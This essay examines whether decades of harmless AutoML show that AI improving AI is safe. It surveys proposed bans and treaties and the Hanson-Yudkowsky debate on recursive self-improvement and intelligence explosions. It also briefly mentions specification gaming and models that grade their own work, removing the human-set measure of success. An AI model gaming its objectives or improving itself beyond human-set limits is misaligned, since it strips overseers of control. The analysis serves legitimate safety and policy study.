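# AutoML's safety record as evidence that AI improving AI is safe

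## What AutoML is and what the proposed bans would prohibit

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses a machine-learning model's settings, structure or training pipeline by automated search instead of by hand. Engineers have used such programs since the 1990s, and they are now a routine part of building models. Campaigners and legislators have proposed restrictions on AI that improves AI. Some opponents point to AutoML and reply that software has done this for decades and nothing terrible has happened as a result. The strength of that argument depends on what AutoML programs do and what the proposals would forbid.

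### How AutoML works

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets them by giving the model examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process many thousands of times.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, and training itself does not adjust them. One is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step. If it is too large, the parameters overshoot good values, and if it is too small, they barely move in the time available. Another is depth, the number of layers of computation in a neural network. To compare settings, engineers test each trained model on examples held back from training, because a model can memorise its training examples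 and still fail on new ones. The result of this test is called the validation score.

AutoML puts a loop around this process:

1. A person fixes the search space (the set of candidate designs that the search is able to try), the score to maximise and the budget.
2. The improver, meaning the system that proposes changes to a model as distinct from the model itself, picks a candidate.
3. The computer trains a model to that design and scores it.
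4. The improver uses the score to choose its next candidate, and the loop repeats.
5. When the budget runs out, the program keeps the candidate with the best score.

Suppose a factory wants to sort photographs of machine parts into ten types. It has 10,000 labelled photographs, and an engineer sets 2,000 aside for validation. The engineer lists four learning rates (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) and five depths (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers). That makes 20 candidates, and the budget is 20 training runs, enough to try them all. The five networks with a learning rate of 0.1 fail to converge and score about 10%, no better than guessing. The best candidate has a learning rate of 0.001 and six layers, and it labels 1,862 of the 2,000 validation photographs correctly, or 93.1%.

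Since every candidate gets a run, the order of the runs makes no difference and step 4 is unnecessary. If the budget had been eight runs, step 4 would have mattered, because after two failures at 0.1 a guided search would have used the other six to try lower rates.

The search produces a configuration (learning rate 0.001, six layers) and a network trained with it. The search program itself does not change, so it will work no better or worse on next month's photographs. The winning network can't improve the program, because a network that sorts pictures of machine parts can't propose learning rates. The search also couldn't have ended outside the grid, which had no candidate with twelve layers or a different definition of success. In symbols, if Λ is the search space and V(λ) is the validation score of a model trained with configuration λ, the program returns the λ in Λ with the highest V(λ)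 among those it tried. A person wrote both Λ and V, and the search rule stays fixed.

The example is a hyperparameter search, the simplest kind of AutoML. Neural architecture search (NAS) applies the same loop to a network's layout, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. There are usually far too many possible layouts to try them all, so the improver's choice of which ones to try matters more. The improver is sometimes a neural network that learns from the scores of its earlier proposals. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", uses experience from earlier tasks to learn a new one faster or to pick a better algorithm for it.

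In these last two cases, something on the improver's side does change, so it isn't strictly true that the search program stays the same, but the change is limited. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classes meta-learning as "non-recursive optimization", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a system in which one component optimizes another. For example, improving a photograph sorter does not improve the program that designs photograph sorters.

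### Recursive self-improvement

The people proposing the bans worry about a process in which each improved AI is better at producing the next improvement. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later formulation to Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 defined recursive self-improvement as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance at some task.

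Software can work on itself without meeting that definition. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying a program that makes other programs run faster to its own source code. The first pass might bring a gain of 20% and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more. Buying more memory does not qualify either, because it makes the system no better at improving itself, but engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify.

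*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that could run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, so it does not require a single AI editing its own code. The loop is defined by each cycle's gains adding to the capacity for the next. An increase in the share of work done by AI is not by itself evidence of that.

This leaves many cases in which AI helps build AI without any demonstrated recursion, including AutoML and much current practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay by the AI company Anthropic, which said that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing research problems remained the bottleneck. The percentage does not show whether each better model speeds up the development of the next, so it does not establish that a recursive process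 has begun.

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues draw a different line, between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed external measure, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the measure or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers fall on the bounded side, as does AutoML, because a person supplies the score and the search cannot rewrite it. But a fixed measure does not rule out feedback. A model that writes faster training code, even if judged only on the code's speed, still gives its successor more training per day. The absence of compounding returns (gains that raise the rate of later gains) therefore has to be shown separately.

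It is also unclear how much human work the definition allows. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group in October 2026 that tried to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. If the process counts as recursive even when people still perform some steps and AI only speeds up the whole, Conitzer writes, "That already seems true today." *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a narrower definition, reserving the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research. A ban using the broad definition would stop work now under way at every large AI company, while a ban using the narrow one might not restrict anyone until a fully autonomous system existed.

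Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a trade-off in any legal threshold for "autonomous self-improvement". One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger that motivated it.

### What the proposals would restrict

The broadest wording is in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, published in 2024 by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing it. One of the plan's safety conditions was that no AI should improve other AIs. Read literally, that covers the factory's search whenever the search program counts as AI. Many search programs would, because they fit a statistical model to past scores to choose the next candidate. The policy meant to enforce this condition applies only to systems "found" by mathematical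 optimization and exempts code that people write, though critics dispute how much this exempts in practice.

ControlAI's later list of policies, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is more specific. It would prohibit "automated AI research" as a precursor of superintelligence, and would require companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. A grid search of twenty runs would not usually be called research, but a statute would need to define where research begins.

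A similar proposal, posted on an online forum for AI safety researchers, draws on control theory to call for a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, above all AI that improves itself or trains other AI. A closed-loop system takes its own results back in as inputs and adjusts to them. An open-loop system cannot do this, so a person has to improve it and has a chance to exercise judgement. AutoML is a closed loop during a search, because the computer trains each candidate model without waiting for anyone's approval. But a person defines the search beforehand and decides afterwards whether to use the winning model. Whether the moratorium would cover AutoML depends on which of these stages it requires a human to control.

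Several members of the United States Congress took up the subject in 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the same bill as a temporary ban on "recursive AI". A ban on self-improving AI could include AutoML while a ban on recursive AI could exclude it, because much software adapts itself but very little, if any, of it is recursive.

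The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a draft bill by Whitesides (2026), would authorize the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology to carry out assessments, a much lighter step than a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, does not include self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. It would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is in place. A system that sorts machine parts falls outside that definition, regardless of how its makers tuned it.

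The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty combines limits on research with limits on the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher. The factory's twenty small networks would use a tiny fraction of either.

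The limits on research are meant to keep a cap on computation effective. Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around any fixed cap, citing estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

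- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required
- training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into "Controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "Banned" work, which they must prevent. The article expressly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics for specific tasks, if the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

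None of these clauses depends on whether a person or a program does the improving. An architecture search for a better drug-discovery model would remain legal. The first restriction would cover a search that found a much more efficient architecture for general-purpose language models, and it would also cover a researcher who made the same discovery by hand. AutoML's long record of harmlessness is a weak argument against this draft, because the draft does not restrict most AutoML.

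The best-known recent initiative, a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", does not propose a ban. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, by Fortune's (2026) count, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for mechanisms to be prepared and does not call for a change in the speed of development now.

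The letter does not define "pacing." The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional reading. This would mean specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds, and encouraging developers who cross one to move staff and computing power into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Routine AutoML would probably not be subject to such a threshold.

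AutoML's record is therefore relevant mainly to the broadly worded bans, which would forbid AI from improving AI at all. If "AI" is used loosely, the factory's search already counts as AI improving AI. The inductive argument from AutoML concerns the safety of such improvement, which is a separate matter from its speed. Its premise is that software has tuned and designed machine-learning models for decades without causing serious harm. Its conclusion is that AI improving AI is routinely safe, and that a ban on it would outlaw ordinary engineering to prevent a danger that has never appeared.

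## The view that decades of AutoML show self-improvement to be safe

In its strongest form, the inductive argument from AutoML has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Since the 1990s, software has chosen the settings, structure and training pipelines of machine-learning models. It has done this a vast number of times, and the share of the design that it chooses has grown in stages.
2. No stage led to serious harm.
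3. When current AI systems improve AI, they do more of the same. They propose a change, test it, and keep it if the score goes up.
4. If a practice has stayed harmless through many extensions, people should expect the next extension to be harmless too, unless someone can point to a difference that matters.
5. Therefore AI improving AI is safe in general, and there is no need to ban it.

AutoML's job grew in stages, and a cautious observer could have predicted trouble at each one. This growth matters because a record of doing one small job for thirty years would be evidence about that job alone.

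### From tuning settings to writing algorithms

Attempts to automate the layout of neural networks began in the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), which cites work by Miller and colleagues in 1989, Kitano in 1990 and Angeline and colleagues in 1994. These early programs evolved networks by keeping a population of designs, copying the better ones with small random changes, and dropping the worse ones. Other researchers automated the learning rule, the formula a network uses to adjust its parameters. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues evolved a rule for a network of four neurons. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes this experiment as an early example of the kind of search it reports.

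*Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zöller and Huber, 2019) reports that companies were already selling hyperparameter tuning software in the 1990s, which ran grid searches for a few classification algorithms. A full grid search tries many poor settings. *Automatic Parameter Selection by Minimizing Estimated Error* (Kohavi and John, 1995) instead used a best-first search, which follows up the most promising settings found so far. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Feurer and Hutter, 2019) notes that researchers soon established that the best settings differ between datasets. People therefore kept needing the software to tune again for each new problem.

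The searches stayed small for about a decade. A typical guided search of the early 2000s tuned two settings of a support-vector machine, a kind of classifier. In 2009, a method called full model selection selected the data preparation, input features and classification algorithm together.

*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012; formally published in 2013) did this on a larger scale by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. The program searched over 39 classification algorithms from an existing software library, along with each one's settings. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than the standard ways of choosing and tuning an algorithm.

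After each trial, Auto-WEKA fitted a statistical model to the error rates measured so far and used it to predict the error rate c(λ) of an untried configuration λ. It then looked for the configuration with the highest expected value of max(c_min − c(λ), 0), where c_min is the lowest error rate so far. If c_min is 10% and the model gives a configuration equal chances of 8% and 14%, its expected improvement is one percentage point, half of the possible two-point gain. A configuration that will almost certainly score 9.5% has an expected improvement of only half a point, so the program tries the riskier one first. This method, Bayesian optimization, became one of the main tools of AutoML.

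*Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, 2015) presented a successor called auto-sklearn, which chose among 15 classifiers and 18 ways of preparing data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. It also used what had worked on similar datasets. It won the first phase of the ChaLearn AutoML challenge, a competition between such systems, and the team tested it on more than 100 datasets.

The next stage was a neural network that designed neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) called this network the controller. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose among four filter heights, four filter widths and four numbers of filters, or 64 combinations, and chose which earlier layers to connect. The system trained each design and used its validation accuracy as a reward, so the controller gradually assigned higher probabilities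 to better designs. The system trained 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at once. After some further tuning, the best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of a similar type.

The controller got better at designing models with practice, which makes it stronger evidence for the argument than any grid search. But this improvement was limited to designing image classifiers and, in a second experiment, one component of a language model. The controller could not apply its skill to its own design.

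Research grew quickly after that. White and colleagues count more than 1,000 papers on architecture search in about two years, and the search spaces in common use contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ designs. Commercial services also grew. *Towards Automated Machine Learning* (2019) dates DataRobot's automated tool to 2015, H2O's to 2016 and Google Cloud AutoML to 2017. *Automated Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, calls AutoML an established field and says that machine-learning researchers were at first very sceptical that it had a future.

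The best single figure for the scale of use comes from Google, whose tuning service, Vizier, has tuned more than 70 million objectives, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each objective is a whole problem, with a budget that can range from tens to millions of trials (*Open Source Vizier*, 2022). But Google's staff also use Vizier to tune ordinary software and even things that are not computations, so the 70 million is an upper limit on the number of machine-learning problems it had tuned by 2024.

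Two systems from 2020 are especially useful to defenders of the argument. One is AutoML-Zero, which Real and colleagues built to search for whole learning algorithms without using layers that experts had designed. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. The programs used 65 operations, mostly mathematics taught by the end of high school. Good candidates were rare, as few as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. The software searched 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, and an experiment typically ran 100 to 1,000 processes for five days, which comes to between 90 billion and 4 trillion programs. Starting from empty programs, the search rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method. It then found programs that beat such networks on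 simple image tasks.

*Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) automated some of the decisions about how to run AutoML itself. The new version did substantially better in ten minutes than the first auto-sklearn did in an hour. This is about as close as AutoML came to improving AutoML, and it caused no trouble. However, researchers designed the second version, and the first version did not produce it.

AutoML-Zero, one of the most ambitious AutoML systems, has a similar limitation because it was deliberately designed without self-improvement. Real and colleagues mention attempts by Lenat in 1983 and Schmidhuber in 1987 to search for programs that improve themselves. They write that they share the goal of finding learning algorithms but "have dropped the self-reflexivity requirement", meaning that their programs do not have to work on themselves.

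The record would be even longer under a looser definition of self-improvement. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) counts ordinary training, even of linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks, because the computer finds the best parameters without human intervention. That definition covers almost all of machine learning, nearly all of which has been uneventful.

The history supports the first premise well. The second is more open to dispute, because automated searches have sometimes found solutions that score well on the stated measure but defeat its purpose, a problem called specification gaming. But none of the AutoML systems described above is known to have caused serious harm by improving a model.

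### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People can draw two conclusions from this history. The modest one is that a ban worded as "no AI may improve AI" would prohibit harmless everyday practice. The strong one is that AI improving AI is safe in general, so no ban is needed.

The modest conclusion can be true even if the strong one is false. A law against chemical reactions in the home would forbid baking bread. That is a good reason to reword the law, but the safety of baking is no evidence that it is safe to make explosives in a kitchen. Similarly, one harmless practice is enough to show that a ban is worded too broadly. To show that the ban is unnecessary, its opponents would need evidence about everything it covers, including systems that people have only recently become able to build.

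A dispute over ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* illustrates the difference. When Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) posted the plan on an online forum, a reader objected to its condition that no AI should improve other AIs. The reader suspected that the condition would be too unpopular to implement or, if softened, too weak to be useful. The reader also suspected that it addressed few dangers the rest of the plan did not already cover.

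The authors asked whether the condition still seemed too onerous, since the policy to enforce it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization. They said that this would affect a very small part of all AI activity and leave most innocuous software alone. The reply was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, seems to fit the definition, because gradient descent finds its parameters, and that if so, the condition was "still fairly onerous".

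The reply is correct about the definition. Gradient descent is a form of mathematical optimization, so every network trained with it is a found system. The rule does exempt code that people write, but the exemption doesn't correspond to any difference in danger, whether the rule applies to the improver or to the model being improved. If it applies to the improver, a grid search is exempt because a person wrote it. Zoph and Le's controller is not exempt, because training produced it, even though it had just two layers of 35 units each. Vizier falls in between, because people wrote its code but it uses numerical optimization to fit a statistical model to past results before it suggests the next trial. If the rule applies to the model being improved, even a grid search is covered whenever it tunes a neural network.

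This is good evidence for the modest conclusion, but the critic did not draw the strong one. The critic wanted a version of the plan that kept its three other conditions and relied more on reactive policy. Someone can therefore reject this clause as too broad and still support strict controls on AI.

A different forum reader raised a similar objection to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post calling for a moratorium on closed-loop systems. The reader pointed out that most advanced manufacturing plants already use closed-loop control, often with neural networks that estimate the state of a process and predict how it will respond to a change. These systems have been in use since the mid-1990s and were among the first commercial uses of neural networks. Self-driving cars and even advanced heating systems use closed loops too.

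These are control systems, not AutoML. A network that helps regulate a chemical process acts on valves and temperatures and does not design or train other models. The comment is therefore an argument against banning closed loops, and has little bearing on whether AI can safely improve AI. The reader also explained that the controllers are safe because engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction each one may change a setting. This supports learning from how engineers constrain such systems, but gives no reason to expect safety where nobody has set limits.

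People who accept the modest conclusion can still look for a narrower rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, for example, aims to identify "actionable risk thresholds" and develop ways of monitoring systems that can modify their own behaviour. A threshold can exempt hyperparameter tuning if it depends on more than whether one program improves another.

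### Who defends the strong conclusion

Few prominent writers, if any, seem to have defended the strong conclusion on the basis of AutoML's record. Even Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed warnings about AI catastrophe, is best known for a different argument. TechSpot reported that when asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, by a forum reader who agrees with him, summarises his best-known reason, which is that there is no evidence that intelligence brings with it a desire for self-preservation or dominance. That claim is about motives and doesn't depend on AutoML's record.

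LeCun also opposed the 2023 proposal to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, favoured more work on safety over a blanket pause. One reason they gave was that newer models had become much less toxic, which is recent progress on a particular problem. They also assumed that safety needs work, which would be odd if AI were routinely safe.

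Other writers make only the weaker claim that AI already improves AI. Scientific American reported that self-improving computers exist "at least in narrow domains", but that the runaway systems I. J. Good imagined do not exist yet. Thomas Woodside's list of examples of AI improving AI supports the same claim. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler went further, arguing that AI was automating more and more of the tasks in AI research. But he expected this to accelerate progress, possibly to the point of recursive improvement across many systems. AutoML's record contains no such process, so it can't show that one would be safe.

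Even some of the people who build self-improving AI reject the conclusion that it is safe. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune expects the technology to be a large net benefit and believes that humanity will inevitably develop it, but also writes that "there are real risks" and that researchers must work carefully to minimise them.

### Who has to prove what

More cautious proponents of the argument hold only that anyone who predicts a break in a long trend must show what would cause it, not that self-improvement is safe. AutoML has grown in scope for decades without disaster, so on this view people who want a ban must explain why the next step is different. Until they do, everyone else may assume that the trend will continue.

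Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, take a similar position on AI catastrophe in general. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, to answer critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They complain that these critics have no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites them. One reader objected that the essay treats empirical evidence as the only kind that counts.

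The demand for a cause is reasonable. Without it, anyone could block any technology by saying the next version might be different, and AutoML's early sceptics would have had as good a case as today's critics of self-improvement. It also makes the debate more productive, because both sides can examine a proposed cause.

But the reader's objection identifies a problem with how people might apply the demand. It is possible to identify what would cause an accident before one happens. Engineers, for example, can show that a bridge will fail under a certain load before any lorry that heavy has crossed it. Critics of self-improvement have a fair chance of meeting the demand if its defenders will accept this kind of explanation, but if defenders will accept only an actual disaster as evidence, nobody can meet it in time for a ban to do any good.

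At least one candidate for such a cause comes from a source that is enthusiastic about self-improvement. *Self-Improving AI* describes how, for most of the history of machine learning, computers searched for better parameters while people kept the data, the objective and the code mostly fixed. Some current models create their own training data and learn to evaluate and reward themselves. In AutoML, a person chooses the measure of success, and a model that grades its own work removes that safeguard. This difference doesn't prove that such a model is dangerous, but it is the kind that the fourth premise requires, and it casts doubt on the third premise, that current systems do more of the same.

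How much evidence to require also depends on what each side proposes. A ban on all automated tuning would disrupt ordinary work at a great many companies, so a legislator could reasonably demand strong evidence that the work is harmful. It would be reasonable to ask for considerably less evidence before limiting a few experiments with systems unlike any in the record, because such a limit would do much less harm if it proved unnecessary, and failing to impose a needed one could be much worse.

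## The view that AutoML's safety does not carry over to research-capable models

Critics of the inductive argument grant that AutoML has done no serious harm, but they attribute this to two limits: the old systems had a narrow scope, and their gains did not compound. A research-capable model, meaning a general model that can propose, code, run and interpret machine-learning experiments, may lack both limits. If these limits are what made AutoML safe, its record gives no reason to think that a system without them would be safe too. Critics offer this explanation to try to meet the demand that anyone who predicts a break in a long trend must show what would cause it.

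### Two reasons for a harmless record

The factory's search program could not go beyond the engineer's grid. It had no information about the company, the internet or the engineer who would read its results, so it couldn't have made a plan that involved any of them. It could only start another training run, and the worst likely outcome was wasted electricity and a network that sorted machine parts badly. Its gains were also one-offs, because the winning network could not improve the search.

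AutoML's narrow scope limits the harm that any one run can do, and its lack of compounding limits how far a series of runs can go. A system can lose one of these limits and keep the other, so a system with broad scope can cause harm without any compounding. Conitzer considers the cybersecurity risks of current AI undeniable after a number of hacking incidents, but finds less direct evidence that an AI could create a significantly more capable successor on its own.

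AutoML-Zero shows that critics need to define narrow scope carefully. It assembled its candidates from basic mathematical operations instead of choosing from a list, so it could reach a wide range of designs. But each candidate could only do arithmetic on numbers in its own memory, and a person had fixed how candidates were scored. These limits on what the designs could affect are a more plausible source of its safety than any limit on which designs it could reach.

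The reply also proves less than some critics want it to. If AutoML was safe because its systems had narrow scope or because their gains did not compound, its record doesn't show whether systems without those limits would be dangerous. Nearly all AutoML systems had both limits, so the record can't show which one mattered either. Someone who accepts the explanation should become less sure that AI improving AI is safe, but needs further evidence to conclude that it is dangerous.

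### Why compilers and EURISKO did not run away

Yudkowsky made the point about compounding in 2008, before most of AutoML's history, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap, within days or weeks, from modest ability to far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected such a leap, so he had to explain why earlier programs that worked on themselves had not made one.

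Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, began with optimizing compilers, which translate human-readable programs into machine instructions and make them run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code can produce a faster compiler, but repeating the process brings no further gain. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so the new compiler performs the same optimizations as the old one, only faster, and a second pass produces the same output as the first.

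Yudkowsky then considered an exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has looked for every possible speedup. A faster version would search further in the same time and find more. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second pass can do 1.2 times as much searching. On the generous assumption that gains rise in proportion to searching, the second pass brings the total speedup to 24% and the third brings it to 24.8%. Because each added gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, the total never passes 25%.

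Yudkowsky calls this ratio k. When k is below 1, the process levels off. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compares the self-optimizing compiler to a person who buys a single bond and doesn't reinvest the interest. Practical experience with compilers fits this. A reader of the 2008 post pointed out that some commercial compilers already used data from a program's runs to guide further optimization, with worthwhile but modest speedups.

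The symbol k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces through new fissions. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts the first self-sustaining reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. Fermi predicted that after the next pull it would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, although k was only 1.0006. Someone relying only on the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Yudkowsky notes that AI need not resemble a pile of uranium, but the story shows that a long series of plateaus can be a poor guide to what happens next when nobody is tracking the quantity that causes them.

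EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, is a harder case because it did work on its own methods of improvement. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design things such as computer chips and fleets for the war game Traveller. Some of these heuristics generated new ones and could be applied to themselves. For example, EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual work was finding a way to write heuristics that could change themselves, usually without breaking.

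EURISKO became champion at Traveller without ever having played a human, but then its improvements stopped leading to new ones. Lenat, who had been helping it by pruning its heuristics, could not get it any further. Yudkowsky attributes this to how EURISKO made changes, which was either by blind variation or by simple rules. He says it lacked insight, his term for the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search.

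In AutoML, gains did not compound because the improved model did not feed back into the system that improved it. EURISKO had that feedback and still levelled off, because each change produced too little improvement. The runaway process that critics fear would need both feedback and a large enough gain from each change, so showing that a model can edit its own training code establishes only the first.

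Lenat instead concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed it without saying what was wrong with it. If lack of knowledge is the main limit, a program gains less by redesigning itself.

But Lenat's explanation doesn't make EURISKO a comforting precedent for research-capable models, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text and so have much of the knowledge he thought EURISKO lacked. It is less clear whether they have insight in Yudkowsky's sense, though Conitzer reports seeing an AI come up with a new research idea in economic theory.

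EURISKO is also questionable evidence. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a contributor to an online forum wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or seriously tried to. He wondered whether EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Lenat pruned the heuristics throughout, so it is hard to know how much of the early progress was EURISKO's own. If most of it was Lenat's, EURISKO is weak evidence for either side about what happens when software improves itself.

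### What Hanson answered

Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had identified a special kind of process. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, he pointed out that many important innovations have added to the things people can improve, and that each addition can help with all the others. He asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as "recursive". Such additions might in principle speed up growth, but changes in the growth rate have been very rare.

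Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had planned for a team to build tools that would help it build better tools. Hanson had asked why Engelbart did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, and that a mouse does not design better mice, so k stayed below 1, meaning each improvement led to less than one further improvement on average. Hanson thought 10% was absurdly low for an office worker with modern tools. Yudkowsky answered that most office work is irrelevant because only gains that go into making better tools can compound.

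A disagreement about method lay behind this. Hanson favours the "outside view", predicting a new case from the record of similar past cases rather than a theory of how the new case works. Psychologists have found that this often works better. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from this year's plans. Hanson argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar things before applying them to the distant future, which he called "just the wrong place to try new things".

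Yudkowsky answered with an example from economics. For a time, unemployment in the United States tended to fall when inflation rose, and policymakers thought they could accept more inflation to get less unemployment, or the reverse. But economists had observed this pattern while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed gave up that restraint to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a trend can depend on conditions that a new policy removes, so forecasters need to model the causes of the trend.

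Lucas's point is a more general form of the two-property reply. In AutoML's case, the trend is the harmless record, and the conditions that held during that record were narrow scope and one-off gains. Lucas's point doesn't establish that those conditions caused the safety, but it does mean that the length of the record alone can't settle whether the safety carries over to research-capable models.

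Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different reference class, meaning the group of past cases used to predict a new one. Hanson chose four great accelerations of growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. The inductive argument uses yet another class, decades of AutoML, and anyone who makes it has to explain why that class is better than the others.

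Hanson's own forecast gives little support to the strong form of the argument. He predicted from his four accelerations that another might come within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to month. He rejects the idea of one system suddenly outgrowing the world, but the growth he expects is hardly routine. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubts a sudden leap because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are each only partly general. If so, no single discovery would improve all of them at once.

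Hanson wrote *Foom Update* when the newest AI systems were impressive demonstrations with little commercial use. He noted that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and concluded that they gave foom little support, though he considered this weak evidence. That observation is now out of date, since AI writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. By the same reasoning, AI's current role in its own development should count as weak evidence for foom.

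Hanson is right to demand abstractions that have worked on familiar cases, and k partly meets that standard. It explains why compilers level off, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But programmers have only seen it work for values below 1, so applying it to a process that keeps accelerating is still the kind of distant extrapolation Hanson warned about.

### Where technical definitions draw the line

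Later writers have tried to define more exactly how AutoML differs from the process critics fear. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program changes its code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. The second is self-improvement, in which software tunes itself or its components but is unlikely to replace its basic algorithm with a fundamentally more capable one. Yampolskiy puts genetic algorithms here, and AutoML belongs with them. At this level, gains come quickly at first and then shrink as the easy ones run out.

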